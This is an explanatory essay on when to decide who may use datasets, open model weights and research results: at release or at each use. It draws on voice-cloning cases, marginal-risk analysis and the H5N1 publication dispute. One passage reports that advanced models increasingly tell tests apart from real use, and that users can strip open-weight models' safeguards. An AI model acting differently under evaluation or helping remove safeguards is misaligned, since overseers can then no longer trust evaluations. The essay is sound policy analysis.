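# Late binding of permissions: judging datasets, model weights and research results at release or at each use

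## What is being released, and when permission is decided

Late binding of permissions means deciding at each use who may use a product of research and for what. Early binding means deciding both at or before release. The timing matters because datasets, trained AI models and scientific findings can be used for harm as well as good, and anyone who has a copy can usually make another. An author who posts a file for anyone to download has made one decision for every later user, including people with purposes the author never imagined. If a company instead keeps the file on its own servers and answers requests, it can make a new decision each time.

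### Datasets, weights and results

A research artifact is a product of research that others can use: a dataset, a trained model's weights, code, or a published result. The term is common in computing. For example, Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied a form on which researchers account for the artifacts they used and made in their papers about language technology. Code is usually released with a dataset, weights or a result, and these three differ a good deal in what a recipient can do with them.

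A dataset is a collection of records, such as recordings, images or measurements. A recipient can search it, correct it, combine it with other data and train a model on it, and may be able to identify the people in it. A dataset or model made from an earlier one is a derivative.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training the model on many examples, which is expensive, but changing them afterwards is cheap by comparison. As NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains, people who hold the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new material), compress it, merge it with another, or run it on their own machines without sending any data to the developer. They can also remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version. A model has open weights if anyone may download, run and modify them.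 The training data and training code often stay private, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". They also point out that opening a model is irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Someone with permission to run a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. It calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on local hardware took at least eight specialised processors, costing $200,000 or more in total, even at reduced precision. Small models can run on a personal computer.

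A published result is the hardest of the three to control because it is knowledge. Readers can repeat the work or build on it, and those who have understood the method still know it if the journal retracts the paper. They are limited instead by whether they have the skill, equipment and material that the work requires.

### Dual use

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Official definitions are often narrower. The European Union's definition covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which leaves out most of the harms a translation program could cause, for example. US biosecurity policy has concentrated on pathogens and on knowledge that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat". *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises that boundary for missing harms that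 arise from context, including those from combining AI and biology.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of artifacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes accidental harms, such as a translation system that reproduces gender stereotypes, and tools whose main purpose is harmful. It is useful for questions of permission because it covers cases in which the maker's good purpose is little evidence of the next user's purpose.

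Almost everything is dual-use in the broad sense, so the label alone is not enough to decide whether to release something. Much of the policy debate focuses instead on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. If ten good voice-cloning programs are already free to download, an eleventh adds little risk. NTIA adopts this test but warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make an unsafe release wise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a series of releases, each adding little risk, can add up to a large increase.

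### Safe and permitted

Deciding whether a use is acceptable involves two separate judgments. One is about safety, meaning whether a release or use is likely to cause harm, and the other is about legitimacy, meaning whether it respects consent, rights and law.

*CANDOR* (2026) combines several existing collections of recordings of people with dysarthria, a condition in which poor muscle control makes speech hard to understand. A free program trained on these recordings to help people with dysarthria make themselves understood might harm nobody and still lack permission. One source agreement allows only scientific understanding and the evaluation of methods, and excludes clinical or commercial deployment. Another extends its prohibition to "any derived data", which is broad enough to cover a small add-on trained on the recordings, even if a charity gives it away. Each ethics approval authorises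 the original study and does not automatically extend to a merged collection or a model trained on it.

Lawful research can also produce results that may be unsafe to publish. In late 2011, for example, two groups of scientists funded by the US government submitted papers on genetic changes to the H5N1 bird flu virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes the dispute that followed over whether publication was safe.

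### Early and late binding

In programming, binding means connecting a name to what it refers to. Suppose a program contains the instruction "save", and several routines could carry it out. If the compiler, the software that turns written code into a runnable program, chooses the routine, the binding is early and every run uses that routine. If the routine is chosen while the program runs, the binding is late. The same line may then write to a disk one time and to a remote server the next, depending on circumstances the programmer could not have known.

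A permission decision determines whether a given person may do a given thing with an artifact. A public download binds that decision early, at release, while a server that checks each request binds it late, at each use. A data archive that vets each applicant falls in between, because it decides after release but only once per recipient rather than once per use.

The analogy does not extend to enforcement. A late-bound program cannot continue until the system has looked up what a name means, but a person with a file on a private disk can use it without asking anyone. Late binding of permissions therefore depends on a checkpoint that the user cannot bypass. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), which builds on a standard format for describing datasets, proposes attaching the rules to the dataset so that software checks them before a run begins. The usual alternatives are to log what happened,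 which prevents nothing, or to tie the rules to the person or program making the request, in which case they do not travel with the data. But the attached rules bind only users whose software checks them.

The term "late binding of permissions" is borrowed from programming and is not established in AI policy. *H-CRSPV* (2026) uses "late-bound" differently, to describe model releases where an authority fixes in advance what must be proved for a release and someone else later chooses how to assemble the proof. The nearest established term in computing is usage control, in which a system enforces conditions while data is being used as well as when access is requested (*Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness*, 2022). In medical research, dynamic consent lets participants revise their preferences during a project. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) pairs it with purpose binding,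 which restricts data to agreed uses and requires review of any proposed new use. The closest term in AI policy is structured access, a general name for controlling who can do what with a model.

### A set of voice recordings

A hypothetical case shows when decisions about permission arise. A hearing laboratory records several hundred volunteers reading sentences aloud, so engineers can test how well hearing aids pick out speech. The laboratory publishes the recordings. A second group cleans them, a developer trains an open-weight speech model on the cleaned set, and a stranger uses the model to clone voices.

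The volunteers and the laboratory's ethics board make the first judgement. They know the purpose of the study and the wording of the consent form, which matters a good deal. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports that consent terms and data-use agreements range from explicit bans on malicious use or re-identification to open phrases such as "agree for future research on health and disease". The volunteers and the board could also have known about voice cloning in general. By July 2024 Microsoft had a model, VALL-E 2, that imitated a voice from a few seconds of audio, and its developers considered it too dangerous for public release, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024). Nobody at this stage could have known who would want to clone a voice or whose voice they would choose.

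When the laboratory publishes, it can see that each file contains a single, possibly recognisable voice. It could restrict downloads to approved applicants or attach terms. Suppose it also relied on a research exemption, a rule that removes a duty from activities that count as research. The laboratory knows that its own work qualifies, but it cannot know whether the next user's work will.

The cleaning group strips out background noise, cuts the audio into sentences and labels each one by speaker. This helps the hearing-aid engineers, but also anyone who wants to teach a machine to imitate a voice. The group can check whether the laboratory's terms cover a derivative. If it publishes in language technology, it will meet the checklist that Jinnath and Zhao studied, whose guidance is that derivatives of data obtained for research should stay in research. The checklist also includes a question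 about potential risks. At EMNLP 2025, a major conference, 53% of main-track authors dismissed that question.

The developer is better informed than anyone at an earlier stage, because a finished model can be tested. Trying it on a few clips of a colleague's voice would show within an afternoon whether it can clone voices. The developer also has the last chance to withhold the weights. Yet when Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people working in language technology, they found that respondents considered misuse mostly while forming ideas and writing papers, and less after submission, although harms are often easier to identify once the artifact exists. The survey had only 48 complete responses, so it is suggestive at best.

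The stranger downloads the model, gives it a clip of a company director and phones the accounts department. Only the stranger knows the purpose, and nobody else sees the model being used on a private computer. The director was never one of the volunteers and has not consented, so this use would be illegitimate even if every volunteer had given perfect consent. The essay *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, would divide the blame according to who controlled each choice, with the developer responsible for training and releasing the model and the stranger for deliberately misusing it.

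Between release and use, it becomes clearer how a dataset, model or result will actually be used, but harder to prevent that use. The argument for deciding permission at release starts from the difficulty of preventing a use later, and the argument for deciding at each use starts from how little is known at release.

The last two steps resemble a real case. On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open model that generates long stretches of speech in up to four voices. Eleven days later it announced that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with the stated intent, and it removed the speech-generation code from its repository. Microsoft based this decision on evidence of how people used the model, but others already had copies of the weights, and users re-uploaded them elsewhere.

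### Forms of release

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, divide the decision of how to release a model into three choices: which part of the model to share, who may use it, and what they may do with it. A developer may, for example, publish the code that runs a model but keep the weights closed, as the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* notes. The table below simplifies a longer scale from Solaiman (2023), *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

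| Form of release | Who holds a copy | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Hosted access: people use the artifact on the owner's servers | The owner | The owner, request by request | The owner, by refusing a request or closing an account |
| Gated release: approved applicants receive copies | The owner and approved applicants | Each recipient; the owner sees only what recipients report | The owner can turn away new applicants and enforce the agreement, but cannot recall copies |
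| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The user, and sometimes a company that rents out the computers | Nobody by technical means; the owner can sue if a license forbids the use |
| Fully open: weights, data and code, with no limits on use | Anyone | As for open weights | Nobody through the terms of release; only the general law applies |

The biggest difference is between hosted access and gated release, where copies start to leave the owner's control. Gating still raises a barrier, but Solaiman calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable systems, since researchers share within their own circles and the owner cannot monitor this. Even with hosted access, the owner sees the requests but not what happens to the answers, so a company that hosts a voice model can read the script and still not know who will hear the recording.

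A use-restricting license permits copying but forbids named uses, and it can accompany any form of release in which copies leave the owner. The license fixes the rule at release, but someone has to apply it later, which is possible only if the violation is discovered. Staged release moves from one row of the table to another as the owner widens access in steps, with testing or observation between them. The owner can stop at any step before copies go out.

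Published results do not fit the table well. A journal can withhold a paper or send its methods section only to approved readers, but it cannot offer an equivalent of hosted access, because readers cannot use a finding without learning it. Datasets fit better, since an owner can keep the records on a server and let researchers run their analyses there.

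## The case for judging at release and the case for judging at use

The main reason to judge an artifact before release is that the owner can still act on the judgment. A developer who discovers a danger the day after publishing a model's weights can do much less about it than the day before. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of large general-purpose models with widely available weights cannot revoke existing copies and usually cannot see how people use them.

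A permission check also screens only the people who submit to it. Suppose a voice model is free to download, and its terms ask users to apply before they clone anyone's voice. A speech therapist may well apply, but a fraudster won't. Once anyone can copy the model, later checks therefore restrict mostly honest users. The owner's decision before release is the last one that also restricts dishonest users. If the model is hosted instead, the fraudster has to ask for access but can lie about the purpose.

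The case for judging at use starts from the fact that the owner cannot know at release what each person will do with a copy. If the hearing laboratory decides once for everybody, it has to treat the voice-cloning stranger and the hearing-aid engineer alike. Most uses are harmless, and some of the good ones require a copy. Kapoor and colleagues mention health and finance companies, which have to protect confidential records, and researchers who need a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Someone who judges each use could allow all of these and still refuse the voice-cloning fraud.

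Dangers also change after release. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length. If users can use prompts to get around such a model's safeguards, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and others can weaken the safeguards further by training the model more. Testing before release has also become harder because advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a judgment at release may already be wrong when the developer makes it.

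Norms about how data may be used also change. Bedoya and Vladeck (2014) recall that in 1987 the US Public Health Service began requiring about 500,000 immigrants a year to take AIDS tests and barring those with HIV from permanent residence. The government ended the ban in 2010, and most people now think this use of medical data was wrong.

But someone judging at each use can lack the information to judge well. A person who asks a model to find flaws in software may be planning an attack or repairing the software, and the request can look the same either way. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) found that practitioners had plenty of risk catalogues and benchmarks but little guidance on which risks mattered for a particular use. A company that hosts a model also decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour,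 whereas people with copies can set their own rules. Some supporters of open release care more about who decides than about the balance of harms.

### The value of waiting

An irreversible act with uncertain effects may be worth delaying even if it looks beneficial on average. Claude Henry established this in economics in 1974, as did Arrow and Fisher (1974) in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In the standard example, a government that leaves a wild valley alone this year can still build there next year, but if it builds now and then learns that the valley was valuable, it cannot restore it.

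The value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Releasing model weights is hard to undo, much like building in an undeveloped valley. If a developer could recall a model, it could release it and see what happened. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same decision a year later, having lost a year of benefits.

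### A two-period example

Suppose an artifact brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 30 in each period that people use it freely. Nobody knows whether it is dangerous until period one ends, when everyone finds out.

If the owner opens the artifact now, each period brings a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 6 (20% of 30), for a net of 4 per period and 8 in total. The owner learns the truth after period one but cannot act on it.

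If the owner withholds the artifact, it has no value in period one. In period two the owner opens it only if it is safe. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, and opening it is then worth 10, so the expected value is 8.

The owner could also host the artifact first. The host refuses some good requests and misses some bad ones, so suppose hosting keeps 70% of the benefit and 30% of the harm. Period one is then worth 7 minus 1.8, or 5.2. Opening the artifact in period two if it is safe adds 8, for a total of 13.2.

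| Policy | Period one | Period two | Total | Total if a rival opens an equivalent after period one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Withhold, then open if safe | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Host, then open if safe | 5.2 | 8 | 13.2 | 9.2 |

Opening and withholding tie because the value of learning equals the value lost by waiting. An owner who withheld the artifact and learned nothing would still open it in period two, for an expected value of 4. Knowing the truth raises this to 8, so the quasi-option value is 4. Withholding also gives up the expected value of 4 from opening in period one, so the net gain from waiting is zero. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth to someone who has waited, from the option value in investment theory, which is the net gain from waiting. A third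 period would break the tie, because opening would then be worth 12 and withholding 16.

In the table's last column, a rival opens an equivalent artifact after period one, so the world gets the benefits and harms in period two whatever the owner does. Learning the truth has no value because the owner cannot act on it, and the value of withholding drops to 4. Hosting still has the highest value, but only because it does better in period one than opening does.

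The 70% figure is an assumption, and a cautious host might keep much less of the benefit. If the host still lets through 30% of the harm, hosting beats opening now as long as it keeps more than 18% of the benefit, or more than 58% if a rival is on the way. Without a rival, a host that kept 70% of the benefit and stopped none of the harm would still beat opening now, because hosting preserves the choice for period two. With a rival, that host would have to stop more than half of the harm.

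Among other simplifications, the example assumes that the owner learns whether the artifact is dangerous at the same time under every policy. In practice, an owner who withholds an artifact learns very little about it, and if the owner learned nothing, withholding would be worth only 4. Hosting lets the owner see how users behave, and opening lets outside researchers examine the artifact itself, so the choice of policy affects what people can learn about the artifact as well as what they can do with it. A danger may also fail to appear in period one. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a first period without harm is weak evidence of safety, and an owner who treats it as proof will open the artifact even if it is dangerous.

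The example also adds benefits and harms together regardless of who receives them. The company director whose voice a stranger clones gets nothing from better hearing aids. The example also leaves out legitimacy, because a total of 13.2 is no substitute for the volunteers' agreement to a use.

### Rivals and the unilateralist's curse

The rival in the example is an assumption, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why one is likely to appear in practice. Suppose several laboratories hold the same finding, each wants only what is good for the world, and publishing would do harm. Each laboratory estimates the value of publishing, and some estimates are too high. Any one laboratory can release the finding by publishing it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory.

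In their model, the true value of publishing is V, and each holder's estimate is V plus an independent random error. If p is the chance that one holder wrongly finds the value positive, the chance that at least one of N holders does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single holder goes wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is about 50% with four holders and about 82% with ten. This can happen even if no one is selfish or biased. But laboratories that read the same papers and run the same tests will share some of their mistakes, so their errors won't be fully independent and the effect will be weaker.

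One of the historical cases Bostrom and colleagues discuss is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

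They propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Holders can discuss the evidence, vote, or defer to an institution. If they cannot communicate, each can require a higher estimate of the initiative's value before acting. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, four holders do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0.

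The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A scheme for judging at use could easily have the same problem. If a dataset combines twenty collections and every contributor must approve each new use, the most pessimistic contributor decides, and the scheme will block a lot of good research.

The obvious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies heavily on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a strong habit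 of deference used to hold unilateral action back, so the curse may have pushed it closer to the right level. Scientists today win prizes for being first, and that restraint may have gone. History is a poor guide here in any case, because if the outcome people fear is rare and very harmful, the record will look good until it happens.

A developer who expects a rival to publish anyway has a reason to go first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should set this reason aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. The three-period example shows why if two developers have equivalent artifacts, can only open or withhold, and each expect the other to open after period one. Opening now is worth 12 and withholding is worth 8, so both open, even though the result would have been worth 16 if both had waited. The advice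 works if enough of the field follows it, but a developer whose rival will certainly publish gains nothing by waiting.

### Marginal risk

The harm in the example should count only the artifact's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. Suppose a speech model is the first to handle a neglected language but clones voices no better than existing free programs. It would bring new benefits, but most of its dangers would already exist. If a dangerous version would add harm of 5 per period instead of 30, opening it now would be worth 18, compared with 15.7 for hosting it first.

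Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

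They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. An earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 such images, but open image models let users with no expertise make pictures of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone. The marginal risk can therefore be considerable even when a harm already exists, because a new tool can make it much easier to commit.

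The February 2024 finding on security flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that growing capability would not much alter the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far more capable, so applying the result to a 2026 release requires repeating the analysis. This seems to be uncommon, as Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

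Much depends on the choice of baseline. An analyst can compare an open release with no release or with hosted access, but a comparison with hosted access has to consider how well the host's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work well, and say that their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

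### When publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Publishing a dangerous finding may also help people protect themselves against it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers or defenders gain more. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A government laboratory may not need the paper, while a casual criminal may not understand it. Publication most helps attackers who can apply a discovery but could not make it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone".

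That zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps skilled teams that could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled people, since a skilled team could write its own from the paper. Trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. A laboratory can therefore change who benefits by publishing some parts and withholding others.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something they did not know and prompts more people to work on a solution. A solution must also exist, and someone must be able to put it in place widely at a bearable cost.

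Software flaws do well on nearly all of these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection. Security researchers therefore tend to tell the vendor first and the public a little later. AI researchers borrowed this practice and its vocabulary in the 2019 debate over text-generating programs, where some of them argued that publishing a dangerous model was the best way to prepare defences against it.

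Other fields show how much this depends on whether a patch is available. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths understandably called this irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems by hand, building by building. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium is worse still, since it helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend against one. Research on a virus can also help attackers more than defenders if no vaccine is in prospect, a worry that arose over the bird flu papers too.

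Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the master keys than the software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can remove. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the developers of Grover, a program that generates false news articles, discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

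A security researcher who delays publication usually knows why and roughly for how long, because the vendor is writing a patch. A developer who holds back a voice-cloning model has no such end date. The developer may still learn something by waiting, but waiting alone will not make phone calls safe from cloned voices.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from theory, without measuring outcomes. They leave out the general benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security.

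### The same dispute in privacy law

In 2014 lawyers and technologists in the United States had a similar argument over whether the law should mainly restrict what personal data companies collect or what they do with it afterwards. Collection corresponds to release because it puts a copy of the data beyond the person's control.

PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report by President Obama's council of scientific advisers, recommended focusing on how data is used. The council reasoned that nobody can tell at collection what a dataset will later reveal, because that may depend on other datasets or on methods not yet invented, and it also cited the "dual-use character of information". It thought that asking people for consent had stopped working. Landau (2015) cites an estimate that an average person would need 244 hours to read the privacy policies of every website she visited in a year.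 Craig Mundie, a council member and senior adviser at Microsoft, had made the same case in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 2014, arguing that the volume of collection made meaningful consent practically impossible.

The council also held that policymakers should treat data, once created, as permanent. Permanence is the chief argument for caution before releasing a model, but PCAST concluded from it that the law can only govern what happens to data afterwards, since the data will exist anyway. Bedoya and Vladeck disputed that premise, replying that companies collect data through deliberate and often expensive decisions, and that some choose not to. A developer deciding whether to publish weights is in the same position, since the copies do not exist until it publishes.

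Control at the point of use also needs a means of enforcement. PCAST wanted tamper-resistant rules that stay attached to every copy of the data and extend to anything a program computes from them, backed by legal penalties. Some such systems were already on sale, mainly to intelligence agencies and large companies. But PCAST conceded that once data appear on a screen, or reach a rogue program unencrypted, someone can copy them without these protections. Its preferred approach, like late binding in general, therefore works best in a controlled environment.

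The privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle attacked the proposal in an essay that September. He objected that calling use regulation "pragmatic" drew attention away from the technology companies, which had designed their products to give off so much data (quoted in Library Chronicles' *Data use regulation*, 2014). The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed the essay. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014), he called the campaign for use-only rules lobbying by American business, and guessed that companies expected to loosen the limits on use gradually once they had the data. *Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie, argued that organisations cannot abuse or lose data they never collected.

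The definition of "use" was also a problem. PCAST did not count analysis as a use unless someone acted on the result. Under that definition, a company could train a model on people's recordings and arguably not have used the recordings until someone used the model.

Bedoya and Vladeck added that limits on use require lawmakers to identify the harmful uses in advance. This is a good objection to a fixed list of forbidden uses, but it is weaker against a judge who considers each use as it arises. Bedoya and Vladeck still wanted to keep such limits, and thought a ban on medical profiling could have stopped the retailer Target from working out which customers were pregnant. They believed the law could control both collection and use.

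The US census is their strongest example against judging at use. In 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality protections on census records, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government then interned many of them. People had answered the census while the protections were in force, and the government already held their answers when it removed those protections.

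## How biology has reviewed dangerous results before publication

Biologists, journals and governments have argued for more than twenty years about which findings are too dangerous to publish. They have tried making the decision at almost every stage, from the grant application to an individual reader's request for the data. Much of the argument has been about American rules, because the United States funds much of the research and attaches conditions to its grants at home and abroad.

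### Open or classified

In 1982 a committee under Dale Corson asked whether the Soviet Union was getting militarily useful knowledge from open research at American universities. It concluded that most university research should stay fully open, that some clearly needed classification, and that lighter controls might be appropriate for a small grey area in between. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985, left out the grey area. Fundamental research was to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security required control, the government was to classify the work. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, and the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) calls it the foundation of US policy on restricting scientific publications.

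Classification suits few biology papers. With narrow exceptions for nuclear weapons and patents, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Its rules also bar it from classifying basic science with no clear connection to national security. Classifying a finding also keeps it from most of the people who might use it to make a vaccine.

That left the grey area to the journals. In 2001 Australian researchers published a paper on a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and later that year somebody posted anthrax to members of Congress and journalists. In February 2003 the editors of major life-science journals declared that some information "presents enough risk of use by terrorists that it should not be published", but admitted that they could not define it with a list. An editor who thought a paper would do more harm than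 good could ask for changes or refuse it. The editors also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the experiments, although that detail is what makes some papers dangerous.

In 2005 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918, and had one paper under review at *Science* and a related one at *Nature*. After the health secretary's office raised concerns, the new board read both papers and recommended publishing them with more explanation of the benefits to public health. *Science* published its paper in October 2005 without the recommended changes. Its editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, wrote a week later that officials could advise but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper", and that the government should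 classify a paper if it was too dangerous to publish.

Earlier that year, the health department had asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to reconsider a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper, and its publishers met with department officials. They then published the paper as accepted, with a commentary.

### The bird flu papers

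The 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu was much harder to settle. By May 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human infections with H5N1 and 357 deaths, but the virus did not pass easily between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam, both with US government funding, separately produced versions that spread between mammals. Kawaoka sent a paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent one to *Science*. Their results suggested that a bird flu pandemic could happen naturally and might help health agencies watch for one, but might also help somebody start one. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was no accepted way to calculate the probability of either outcome, and experts could reach different but equally valid conclusions.

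In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full because it judged that the harm would exceed the benefit. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, and it urged the government to find a secure way to give those details to researchers and health officials who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the advice and passed it to the journals. The department had paid for the research but had no authority over the journals, which held the papers back voluntarily. In January many leading influenza researchers, including both groups, paused this line of experiments to give policymakers time.

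Nobody found a workable way to share the missing details. In February the World Health Organization convened a small group of influenza and public health experts, who identified obstacles to sharing them in national laws and international agreements. Under one agreement, countries that supply virus samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research. If they could not see the results, they might stop sending samples. The group recommended publishing both papers in full.

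American law created problems too. As the National Academies explain, the government must release unclassified records on request unless an exemption applies, so a federal archive of the missing details might not have stayed private. US export rules largely exempt published research, but authors who agree to withhold part of a paper can lose that exemption and may then need a license to show that part to a foreign colleague.

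On March 29 and 30, 2012, the NSABB met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further changes. It cited new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data about the disease and a classified briefing. The majority concluded that the papers posed no immediate threat and could help public health. The board also considered how withholding the details would affect pandemic preparedness and international relations, but did not say how much weight it gave each factor. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because some of the evidence was secret.

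The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the first judgment of the danger was wrong. In December the board recommended a compromise that depended on a system for limited sharing. By March that system did not exist, and the government could not make anyone withhold the details. When the board recommended publication, it again asked for such a system.

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to apply for an export permit under European Union rules, because it considered sending the paper to an American journal an export of sensitive technology. Fouchier thought the work was basic research, which the rules exempt, but applied under protest and received the permit in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the government had been right. Export permits normally cover a named recipient, but a permit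 to publish gives everyone access, so the Dutch government was in effect deciding for all later readers at once.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2 and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided not to redact key findings or restrict them to selected readers in future. Philip Campbell, its editor-in-chief, later explained to the National Academies that redaction prevents other scientists from checking and extending the work. He also doubted that anyone could run a system of selective access, because someone would have to hold the data, set the criteria and decide who met them, and a university laboratory would have to keep what it received confidential.

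### Why the manuscript stage came too late

In 2004, a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had warned against starting review with manuscripts, because by the time researchers submit a paper, they have often presented early results at meetings and discussed them with colleagues. The committee still wanted some review at publication, since a journal reaches the widest audience, but only in addition to earlier review. Review at publication had another weakness in the bird flu case. Withholding the papers could not prevent a laboratory accident, because the altered viruses already existed.

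Authors also have strong reasons to resist at that stage. They have spent years on the work, and their careers depend on publishing it. If a journal refuses the paper, they can try a journal in another country or post the paper online themselves. Few editors have the training to recognise a security risk, and the virologist Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that it was unfair to ask them to.

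The evidence suggests that journals rarely reviewed papers for biosecurity risk. Of 155 biomedical journals that answered a 2011 survey, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors, about three-quarters accepted a duty to consider biosecurity, but only 11 had experience of such a review and none had refused a paper on those grounds. *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and journals eventually published all six.

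These figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors fail to notice them. The National Academies could not tell which, because nobody collects data across journals on papers that editors change or reject for security reasons.

Withholding details is easier when the authors want to do it. In 2013 researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that causes botulism. Because they knew of no antidote to its toxin, they chose to withhold its genetic sequence until one was found. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins worked, so the danger was smaller than the researchers had feared. The mousepox and milk papers may also have been less useful to an attacker than they first seemed. Some scientists think nobody would have discovered this if specialists in other fields had not been able to read them.

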